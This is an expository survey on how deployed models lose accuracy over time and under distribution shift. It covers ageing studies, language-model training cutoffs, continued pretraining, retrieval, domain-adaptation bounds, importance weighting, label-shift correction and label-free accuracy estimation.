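The accuracy a deployed model loses over time has two parts. One is ageing, the amount by which the old model trails a freshly trained one. The other is the change in the task's difficulty, which affects fresh models too. Suppose a spam filter falls from 95% accuracy to 90% in a year, and a filter trained today would reach 92%. Ageing then explains 2 of the 5 points lost, and harder mail explains the other 3. An update could recover only the 2 points lost to ageing. A study that follows a single frozen model measures only the total loss, so it can overstate ageing when the task has become harder.

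### Shapes of decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied ageing across several industries. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and fitted four standard kinds of model to each, from linear regression to neural networks. In each simulated deployment, a model learned from one year of data ending on a random date $t_0$ and then made predictions for a period $a$ days later. They divided its mean squared error there by its error at the time of training:

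$$E_{\text{rel}}(a) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + a)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" found degradation in 91% of 128 pairings of model and dataset, but the pattern varied. A linear model of the weather in Basel barely degraded for several years. A neural network trained on the same data stayed accurate for about a year, then its error rose sharply. Other models got worse gradually. In some of the hospital and airport data, the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. Some models kept a low median error while the gap between their good and bad runs widened, which an average would hide.

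The seasonal pattern in a model's error depends partly on the training window. A network trained on three months of weather had a stronger yearly cycle in its error, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year, presumably because its training data didn't include the other seasons. A longer window covers more of the cycle but also includes older data.

Vela and colleagues show that two models can age differently on the same data, so the same drift can make one model much less accurate and leave another unharmed. They go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, because a frozen model's expected error can't change unless the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. They excluded datasets with abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but this doesn't rule out drift, since that quantity's relation to the inputs can change without any visible jump.

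$E_{\text{rel}}$ can also rise because the data have become harder to predict, not just because the model has aged, since it compares each model's error with its own earlier error. For example, if a share rises from $100 to $200 and a model's typical error stays at 1% of the price, its mean squared error goes from 1 to 4. $E_{\text{rel}}$ quadruples, though a fresh model might do no better. Random start dates don't solve this, because the test data always come later than the training data.

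### A classifier that fell below chance

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, provide a case with a better comparator. They trained a text classifier on three months of Stack Exchange questions from 2024 to predict whether a question would be in the top 40% or the bottom 40% by views. Without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell steadily from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over the next 52 weeks.

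A value below 0.5 means that the classifier ranks an unpopular question above a popular one more often than the reverse. At 0.45, it orders 45 out of 100 such pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would order 55 correctly. If the patterns it learned no longer predicted views at all, the value would be near 0.5. To score lower, it must rely on a pattern that now predicts views in the opposite direction. For example, questions about a new programming tool might get many views in its first months and few once the common problems have answers. Reversing the ranking is rarely practical, because an operator needs fresh view counts to discover the change and could use them to train a new model instead.

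Fono and colleagues retrained a second copy every 13 weeks, and it mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, so popularity remained fairly predictable. By the end of the year the frozen classifier trailed the retrained one by at least 0.2, roughly two-thirds of its own total fall. This gap slightly understates the effect of ageing, because the retrained copy was itself up to three months old.

### Can past models predict the next one?

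If models went out of date in a regular way, engineers could extrapolate the trend to update a model without new data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on six tasks. Two of them, language modelling and summarisation, used news from 2012 to 2016 and T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

One experiment compared a model trained on news up to January 2012 and then frozen with a model updated every month. On later news, the frozen model's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated model's. Both were tested on the same articles, so the gap can't be explained by the later news being harder to predict. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally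 likely tokens. A 30% increase in perplexity adds $\ln 1.3 \approx 0.26$ to the average loss per token.

Madaan and colleagues then asked whether a stored series of past models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$, where each $\theta$ is a full set of weights, could produce a better model for the future than the latest one, $\theta_t$. They tried two families of methods. *Interpolation* takes a weighted average of past weights:

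$$\tilde\theta = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \alpha_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=0}^{t} \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a model whose weights are all zero, so mixing in some of it shrinks the latest model's weights towards zero. *Extrapolation* continues in the direction of the last change:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

The step size $\alpha$ was chosen using only past data, by checking which value would have worked best for the current period. Each model in the series started from the previous one's weights.

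The other four tasks come from Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2022 to study natural shifts over time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the next ten years for the portraits, three for the headlines, and six for the papers and satellite images.

| Task | Data from | Latest model | Average of past models | Extrapolated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
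| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 12.5 |

These tasks used smaller networks suited to images or short texts. Three methods designed for domain generalisation also scored below the latest model on all four tasks. Training on all past data gained half a point on the satellite images but lost 4.5 points on the papers. A method that penalises changes to important old weights was ahead on the portraits by less than the variation between runs, and fell to 18.0% on the satellite images.

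Shrinking the latest model's weights was the only change that didn't clearly hurt. It helped a little on news, where repeated fine-tuning had made the weights grow and probably left the model overconfident. In a test on summaries two years ahead, shrinking the small T5 model's weights by about 4% lowered its perplexity from 7.66 to 7.59. On the Wild-Time tasks, not shrinking the weights at all worked best. No method of interpolation or extrapolation consistently beat the latest model.

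### Why the trend doesn't continue

Past data alone can't determine future data, because they don't rule out changes such as a swap of the labels "cat" and "dog". A forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the data change, for example that the rule linking inputs to labels changes smoothly.

Smooth change may not be enough either, because extrapolation magnifies noise. Suppose each stored weight equals a point on a straight path plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Projecting the last step $k$ periods ahead gives $(1+k)\theta_t - k\theta_{t-1}$, whose noise has variance

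$$\big((1+k)^2 + k^2\big)\,\sigma^2$$

That is 5 times the latest model's variance when predicting one period ahead and 313 times when predicting twelve, so the trend has to be strong to outweigh the added variance.

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. The difference between two sets of weights may therefore reflect chance in training more than any change in the world. Starting each model from the previous one keeps successive weights close together, and Madaan and colleagues found that this improved both interpolation and extrapolation on news. But when they tuned the step size on future data, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means moving the weights backwards.

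They also built an artificial problem in which extrapolation works. The true coefficients of a linear rule followed a cubic curve over time. Only one set of linear-model coefficients fits the rule, so the fitted coefficients followed the same curve, and extrapolating them predicted the next ones well. The same method did much worse for a small neural network fitted to the same data. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith had reported successful extrapolation for language models in 2024, but Madaan and colleagues point out that the earlier method used unlabelled data from the future and labelled future examples for tuning.

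### Language models past their cutoff

A large language model has a *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain no text. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how models age. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text from each of three large web collections, then tested it on the text from all the other years. To remove the effect of some years' text being harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. The difference, which is the first bracket in the formula at the start of this section, grew smoothly as the training and test years moved further apart. It was larger when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text.

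Some of the change in web text comes from how people collect it. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. This is a distribution shift for a language model even if nobody on the web started writing differently.

Without a more recently trained model for comparison, a model's scores can rise or fall on newer questions. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions sorted by the date of their source. As the sources got newer, accuracy fell at predicting citations in scientific papers and rose on questions about news. The news questions end in 2020, long before GPT-5.6 existed, so time since the training cutoff can't explain the rise.

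They also found that test results go out of date. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, a model's score in one year predicted its score the next year with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. On monthly data, forecasting methods that followed the trend did better still. A model's accuracy is a single number with a fairly regular history, so it is much easier to extrapolate than millions of weights.

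The best-known measurements of accuracy loss after the training cutoff come from Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. They used language models to write 31,510 questions from daily news, then tested eight models without letting them look anything up. Two of the eight, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had also helped produce the questions. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice.

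Accuracy was already declining before the training cutoff, and it did not always decline faster afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, scored 81.2% on true-or-false questions about 2020 and 74.4% on those about 2023. GPT-4's yearly decline on multiple-choice questions rose from 4.2% before its cutoff to 18.5% after it, but its decline on true-or-false questions slowed from 5.8% to 2.0%.

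Several things besides ageing could contribute to these curves. The questions test memory up to a model's cutoff and forecasting after it. Accuracy fell faster for all the models from about September 2021, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contain less text about later events, but harder questions would produce the same pattern. They also switched the question-writing models in October 2024 and counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two models below 50% on true-or-false questions.

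Whether a model does worse on material from after its training cutoff depends partly on what the question asks for. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn theorems from 26 months of mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems that require several steps of reasoning. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). When they instead blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers, the three models they tested did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse on abstracts from after their cutoffs. On abstracts from an earlier collection, three other models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse.

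A model can work through a new theorem, but it can't recall the wording of an abstract it has never seen. A drop after the cutoff can also mean that the earlier score was too high because the model had seen the answers during training. This makes $R_s(f_s)$ in the formula look too small, so the difference looks like an effect of time.

### What continued pretraining restores

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on new text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this for six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using web pages collected after their cutoffs, and tested them on Dai and colleagues' news questions. Averaging their results over the six models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

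| Question type | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| True or false | +5.4 | +4.6 |

The multiple-choice gains look like new knowledge, since nearly all of them are on new events. On true-or-false questions, the models improved just as much on events from before the cutoff, so those gains don't look like new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on old events mainly to repetition, as 60 to 70% of the web addresses in a new crawl had appeared in earlier ones. The models may also have become better at this type of question, because five of the six improved even on questions from pages published after the new training data ended.

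Every model's average score on thirteen tests of general ability changed by less than one percentage point, but many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about new events, the model that gained most changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across all training runs, about 0.6 answers became wrong for each one that became right. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, because a model that guesses twice will often give different answers.

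The value of keeping old training data depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated language models on 114 monthly web crawls in sequence, from 2013 to 2024. On general web text, models updated only on new pages forgot much of the old, while models updated on a mix of old and new pages did nearly as well as models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Old pages also helped with mathematics and with the documentation of NumPy, a stable programming library, but could hurt with PyTorch, which changes quickly.

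### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval adds documents to a model's input without changing its weights. Dai and colleagues gave models the five most relevant news articles published before the day each question was settled. Recent articles generally helped, but accuracy still declined over the years. This was a hard test because the models still had to forecast the event.

Questions about events that have already happened are easier to answer, provided that the search finds the right page. Dai and colleagues simulated a successful search by supplying the article each question came from, and accuracy approached 90%. Mixtral 8x7B's refusal rate fell from 14–28% without the articles to 0.5–4.2% with them. Retrieval can therefore supply most of the missing facts.

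Most models still did somewhat worse on later questions, even when given the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' internal representation of language and the world is out of date, which retrieval doesn't change. But the later questions may simply have been harder to answer from the articles provided. Giving the same articles to models with different cutoffs but otherwise similar training would separate the two explanations. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the remaining loss may be smaller for newer models.

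Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with a search limited to articles from before its own cutoff than with no articles at all.

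## What can be guaranteed after a shift without labels from the new distribution?

The studies described so far used labels for the new data to measure losses. Operators often have only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They can use these to put an upper limit on the target risk only by making an assumption about the target labels that the data can't confirm.

### The divergence bound

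The classic limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers, and risk here means the error rate. Let $D_S(h,h')$ be the probability that two models $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a random source input, and $D_T(h,h')$ the same for a target input. For every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$,

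$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source risk $R_S(h)$ can be estimated from labelled source data. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the shift can change the disagreement between any two models in the class:

$$\tfrac12 d(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|D_S(h,h') - D_T(h,h')\big|$$

The last term is $\lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the model with the lowest total error on the two distributions.

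The proof takes three steps. If $h$ is wrong on a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + D_T(h,h^*)$$

By the definition of the divergence, moving from target to source changes the disagreement by at most half of $d$:

$$D_T(h,h^*) \le D_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d(S,T)$$

And if two models disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong:

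$$D_S(h,h^*) \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$$

Putting the three together gives the bound, with the two errors of $h^*$ adding up to $\lambda$.

The invented spam filter's error rate rose from 5% to 20% when spammers changed their habits. Suppose the shift changes the rate at which any two filters disagree by at most 10 percentage points, and the filter with the lowest combined error on old and new mail misclassifies 5% of the old and 7% of the new. The upper bound on the original filter's error rate on new mail is then 5 + 10 + (5 + 7) = 27%.

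The divergence can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using only rules of the form "$h$ and $h'$ disagree here". If such a rule misclassifies 10% of each group, half the divergence is at least $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure because the more obvious one, the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs, cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

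The joint error does need target labels, because it includes $R_T(h^*)$. In practice people assume that it is small.

Even with a small $\lambda$, the bound is usually loose. It covers the worst pair of models in the class, though the operator cares about one model. Cartoons are easy to tell from photographs, so half the divergence between them may be close to 1. The bound then permits any error rate, even if the classifier gets most cartoons right. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs per distribution also adds a sampling term, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

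$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For a linear classifier on 100 features, it is 101. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is 1.79, so the bound guarantees nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the sampling term to 0.05 would take about 23 million inputs from each distribution.

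The bound also inspired methods that remove the divergence by training a network's internal features to have the same distribution on source and target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* in which the features match and the source error is low, but adaptation still fails, because matching the features can raise $\lambda$. Suppose half the old mail is spam but only 10% of the new. If the features have the same distribution in both, any filter that uses them flags the same share $p$ of each. Its error is at least $|0.5-p|$ on the old mail and $|0.1-p|$ on the new, and these add up to at least 0.4. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues therefore match the features within each class and let the class frequencies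 differ.

### Identical data, opposite labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can do without the assumption about $\lambda$. Their construction uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The target points all have label 1 in case A and label 0 in case B.

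Cases A and B have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, but opposite target labels. A given method must therefore return the same model in both cases. Each of the model's target predictions is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two target error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point can have conflicting labels. The divergence is also small. Two models that label everything to the left of a cutoff 1 and everything else 0 disagree only on the interval between their cutoffs, and the shares of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most 0.001. Only $\lambda$ distinguishes the cases. It is 0 in case B and 0.999 in case A, so the divergence bound is 0.1% in case B and 100% in case A, and it is correct in both.

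A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ aren't enough for a guarantee if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, and also assuming covariate shift doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Requiring every target point to have some probability in the source doesn't help much either, because that probability can be so small that no realistic sample would contain the point.

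In practice, labels rarely alternate from one point to the next, and most methods depend on this because they assume that similar inputs have similar labels. But Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples required can still grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect rule for the target. In some settings, most of these samples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

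### Importance weighting and its price

Under covariate shift, the source data contain the right labels but the wrong mix of inputs. *Importance weighting* corrects the mix by multiplying each source example's loss by the ratio of the two input densities:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big] = R_T(f)$$

The equation holds because multiplying $p_S(x)$ by $w(x)$ gives $p_T(x)$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target. It requires that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source.

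The price is variance. Suppose two groups make up 99% and 1% of the source but 50% each of the target. Examples from the large group get the weight $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$, and those from the small group get $0.5/0.01 = 50$. The mean weight is 1, and the mean squared weight is

$$0.99 \times 0.505^2 + 0.01 \times 50^2 \approx 25.25$$

If the losses vary equally in both groups, a weighted average over $n$ source examples is about as precise as a plain average over $n/25.25$ target examples, so 10,000 source examples give about the same precision as 396 target examples. Precision falls because only about 100 of the 10,000 come from the small group, which makes up half of the target. For an error rate near 20%, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.8 percentage points to about 4.

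Weighting can also do harm when covariate shift doesn't hold. In an example by Ben-David and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The label is 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Each model predicts 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, while weighting moves it to 1. If the target labels are 1, as in the source, the weighted model gets every target input right and the ordinary one gets every input wrong. If the target labels are 0, the results reverse. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, and *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally hard or impossible to identify from such data.

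### How fast the error can shrink

If no weight exceeds $B$, a model's excess risk on the target is at most $B$ times its excess risk on the source. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) calls this standard bound overly pessimistic, but it can be exact. If the small group makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target, an excess error of 1% on the source could come entirely from getting that group wrong, and the excess error on the target would then be 50%.

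A better bound holds for predictors that add a simple function of some features to a complex function of others. Roughly, a large shift in the features used by the simple function multiplies only that function's error, and a model learns the simple function quickly. In experiments, deep networks were also consistently more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, worked out the best possible rates for a broad family of regression problems. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve by minimising squared error plus a penalty on roughness. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and weights of at most $B$, the expected squared error on the target shrinks like

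$$\frac{\sigma^2 B D}{n} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left(\frac{\sigma^2 B}{n}\right)^{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+1}}$$

The left-hand rate is for models with $D$ free coefficients, and the right-hand rate is for richer classes, in which a larger $\alpha$ means smoother curves. No method can improve on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor for the worst shift with that $B$. In both formulas, $n$ source samples count as $n/B$. For the two groups that is 200 instead of 396, because the rate has to cover every shift with weights up to 50.

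Kernel ridge regression reaches these rates without using the weights. It needs only $B$, to set the roughness penalty, which must be weaker when the shift is larger. A fixed limit on roughness works just as well without a shift, but under a shift its error can be as large as $B^3/n^2$ for $\alpha = 1$. With a million samples and $B = 10{,}000$, that is about 1, against about 0.05 for ridge regression, ignoring constants. The fixed limit makes the fit less accurate where source inputs are rare, and many target inputs may lie there.

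Often the weights have no upper bound $B$. If the source is a normal distribution with variance 0.9 and the target has variance 1, the weights grow without limit in the tails. Their mean square is still only 1.006, so the shift reduces the effective sample size by less than 1%. Ma and colleagues bound the mean square by $V^2$ and show that weighted ridge regression with weights capped at $\sqrt{nV^2}$ achieves the same rates with $V^2$ in place of $B$, up to logarithmic factors. For the two groups the cap is about 502, so it leaves the weights unchanged. If the source variance is 0.5 or less, the mean square is infinite and this guarantee no longer applies.

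### When plain training is enough

Weighting is unnecessary if the model class contains the true rule. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models with a fixed number of parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed source labels most probable. They prove that, with enough data, its excess risk on the target is at most of order

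$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\,I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of source and target. The inverse of $I_S$ measures how uncertain the source data leave each parameter, and $I_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the target.

For two groups with a separate average outcome to estimate in each, the trace is $0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 \approx 50.5$, compared with 2 without a shift. The shift therefore multiplies the excess risk of maximum likelihood by 25.25, which equals the mean squared weight. In other cases the increase is far smaller. In linear regression with 100 independent standard normal inputs, moving the target's centre by 10 standard deviations raises the trace from 100 to 200, so the excess risk only doubles, although the weights are unbounded.

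But if the model is wrong, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to a poor answer for the target. Suppose the average outcome is 0 in the large group and 1 in the small one, but the model uses a single number for both. Maximum likelihood on the source converges to 0.01, while weighted maximum likelihood converges to 0.5, the best single number for the target. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted maximum likelihood has a $1/n$ rate in such cases if the weights are bounded.

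Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close to containing the true rule. But a model that flexible may also contain many other rules that fit the source equally well and differ on the target, such as one that tells cows from camels by the grass. In that case $I_S$ has no inverse and the theorem doesn't apply. Weighting may not help such a model either. Ge and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Zhai and colleagues that, in linear models with more parameters than examples, reweighting gives the same solution as ordinary training once the training error reaches zero.

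### Doubly robust estimation

In practice the weights are unknown, and errors in estimating them carry over to the model. *Doubly robust* estimation reduces this problem by adding a pilot model $\hat f_0$, a first guess at the rule. With estimated weights $\hat w$, it chooses the $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i}\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(\hat f_0(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j}\big(\hat f_0(x_j)-f(x_j)\big)^2$$

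The sum on the right fits $f$ to the pilot's predictions on the target inputs. The sum on the left uses the source labels to correct for errors in those predictions. If the weights are right, the pilot's terms cancel on average, leaving importance weighting. If the pilot is right, errors in the weights don't change which $f$ is best.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, give the first bounds for finite samples. When the class contains the true rule, the excess risk is at most

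$$4\,\|\hat w - w\|\,\|\hat f_0 - f^*\|$$

plus terms for sampling error and the richness of the class. The norms are root-mean-square errors on the source, and $f^*$ is the true rule. Because the errors multiply, two mediocre estimates can be enough. If each error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Importance weighting alone would need weights that are accurate to $n^{-1/2}$.

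Lee and Ma also state a faster $1/n$ rate for models with a fixed number of parameters. They say it holds however poor the weights and the pilot are, which can't be right in general. If the true average is 0.4 in each of the two groups, every weight is 1 and the pilot always guesses 0, the formula above gives 0.79 for the large group and 0.008 for the small one, even with unlimited data. The rate holds only if the product of the errors in the weights and the pilot shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. In the setting this rate covers, plain maximum likelihood is already close to the best possible, so the method would be most useful where the model class is wrong, which neither bound covers.

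### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift the unknown is the new class frequencies, and the model's own mistakes reveal them. Take the filter that catches 60% of spam and flags 2% of good mail. Pure label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If the filter now flags 7.8% of messages, the share of spam $s$ must satisfy

$$0.60\,s + 0.02\,(1-s) = 0.078$$

so $s$ is 10%. With more classes, let $C_{ij}$ be the probability on the source that the model predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$. This table is the *confusion matrix*. If $\mu_i$ is the share of target inputs for which the model predicts $i$, and $w_j$ is the new frequency of class $j$ divided by the old one, then

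$$\mu = C\,w, \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu$$

This is the method that Lipton and colleagues proposed. It works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as $C$ has an inverse.

If half of the old mail was spam, the weights are 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for good mail. The operator can retrain with these weights or apply the Bayes' rule correction from the pneumonia example, multiplying each predicted probability by its class's weight and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

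A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 new messages, the estimated spam share is 10%, give or take 2.9 percentage points, because the equation divides the sampling error by $0.60 - 0.02 = 0.58$. If the filter caught only 10% of spam, the divisor would be 0.08 and the margin of error would be much wider. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gets a more precise estimate from the same data by refining a rough guess of the frequency ratio in stages until it is statistically efficient.

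The correction fails if spam itself changes. Suppose the filter now catches only 30% of spam, and 10% of the mail is still spam. It flags 4.8% of messages, and the equation gives a spam share of 4.8%, less than half the true figure. A flagged share below 2% or above 60% would rule out pure label shift, but 4.8% is between those limits, so this check misses the error.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

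An engineer may have to fix a model before any target data arrive. *Distributionally robust optimisation* then trains for the worst case in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible targets:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;R_Q(f)$$

If the target distribution lies in the set, the model's risk on it can't exceed the worst-case risk over the set. There is no guarantee outside the set, so whether the bound applies depends on which set the engineer chooses.

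A natural set of distributions to consider is those in which no example is more than $B$ times as likely as in the source. The worst of these puts all its probability on the $1/B$ of the source where the loss is highest. For a model with a 5% error rate on the source, the worst-case error is 10% if $B = 2$ and 100% if $B$ is 20 or more. A set this broad is of little use for error rates, because the worst case is always $B$ times the source error, capped at 100%, so the model with the lowest source error also has the lowest worst-case error.

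Sets built from known groups are more useful. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of the two groups, the worst-case error is the higher of the two groups' errors. Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 4% in the large group and 40% in the small one, while robust training gives 10% in both. Robust training then lowers the worst-case error from 40% to 10%.

| Share of the small group in the target | Ordinary training | Robust training |
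|---|---|---|
| 1% (no shift) | 4.4% | 10% |
| 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

Robust training lowers average accuracy by 5.6 points if the distribution doesn't change, and it improves average accuracy only if the small group grows to more than a sixth of the target distribution. This tradeoff arises because the model can't do well on both groups at once. A large network often reaches almost zero loss on every training group, and then optimizing the worst-case loss changes little, even if the network does badly on new cases from the small group.

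Simchowitz and colleagues note that it is generally hard for any method to beat ordinary training on benchmarks with shifted data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found. This is a reason to use robust training only when the engineer can name the groups and cares about performance on the worst one.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even if an operator can't improve the model, it helps to know how accurate it still is. One can estimate this by computing accuracy on source data with importance weights. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume $p(y\mid x)$ hasn't changed. Other methods use the model's own confidence or the agreement between models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from the model under test, whose outputs are biased after a shift,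 and adds a second, more general model as a check.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for a limit instead of a best guess. Their method, Dis², starts from an exact equation. If the true labelling rule $y^*$ is the same on source and target, then

$$R_T(f) = R_S(f) + \big(D_T(f,y^*) - D_S(f,y^*)\big)$$

The rule $y^*$ is unknown on the target, so a second model, the *critic*, stands in for it. The critic is trained to agree with $f$ on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs as often as possible. The bound assumes that disagreement with $f$ rises from source to target at least as much for the critic as for the true rule. Suppose the spam filter errs on 5% of old mail, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old messages and 18% of new ones. The estimated upper limit on the filter's error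 on new mail is $5 + (18 - 2) = 21\%$. With 5,000 messages from each distribution, a sampling allowance for 99% confidence adds 4.8 points, so the filter's accuracy on new mail should be at least 74%, and it is actually 80%.

This bound is much tighter than the divergence bound because it concerns one model instead of the worst pair of models. The critic is a simple linear model on top of the network's features or its output scores. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that these features let some simple rule be accurate on the target, and that the true rule isn't chosen to give $f$ a high error.

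In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) found that the critic is often too pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, its training pushes it to agree with $f$ on source inputs and disagree on similar target inputs. ODD trains another classifier to tell the two distributions apart, and gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. It assumes that $f$ errs no more often on the target than on the source where the two overlap. The table gives their results on benchmarks, mostly of images, for networks trained without feature matching.

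| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| Dis², from features | 28.4 | 100% |
| Dis², from output scores | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD, from features | 25.4 | 99% |
| ODD, from output scores | 11.9 | 93% |

Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a cutoff set on source data. Its estimates are closest to the true accuracy on average, but they are too high in 71% of cases. ODD from output scores is closer than Dis², but it overestimated accuracy about 7% of the time, above the 1% failure rate that Mishra and Liu allowed. Those overestimates were small, averaging 2.9 points.

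Dis² and ODD give valid limits on error less often when networks are trained to make source and target features match. With output scores, the limit was valid in only 75% of cases for Dis² and 73% for ODD. Matching can discard the information that separates the classes, and the overlap between source and target features is then falsely reassuring.

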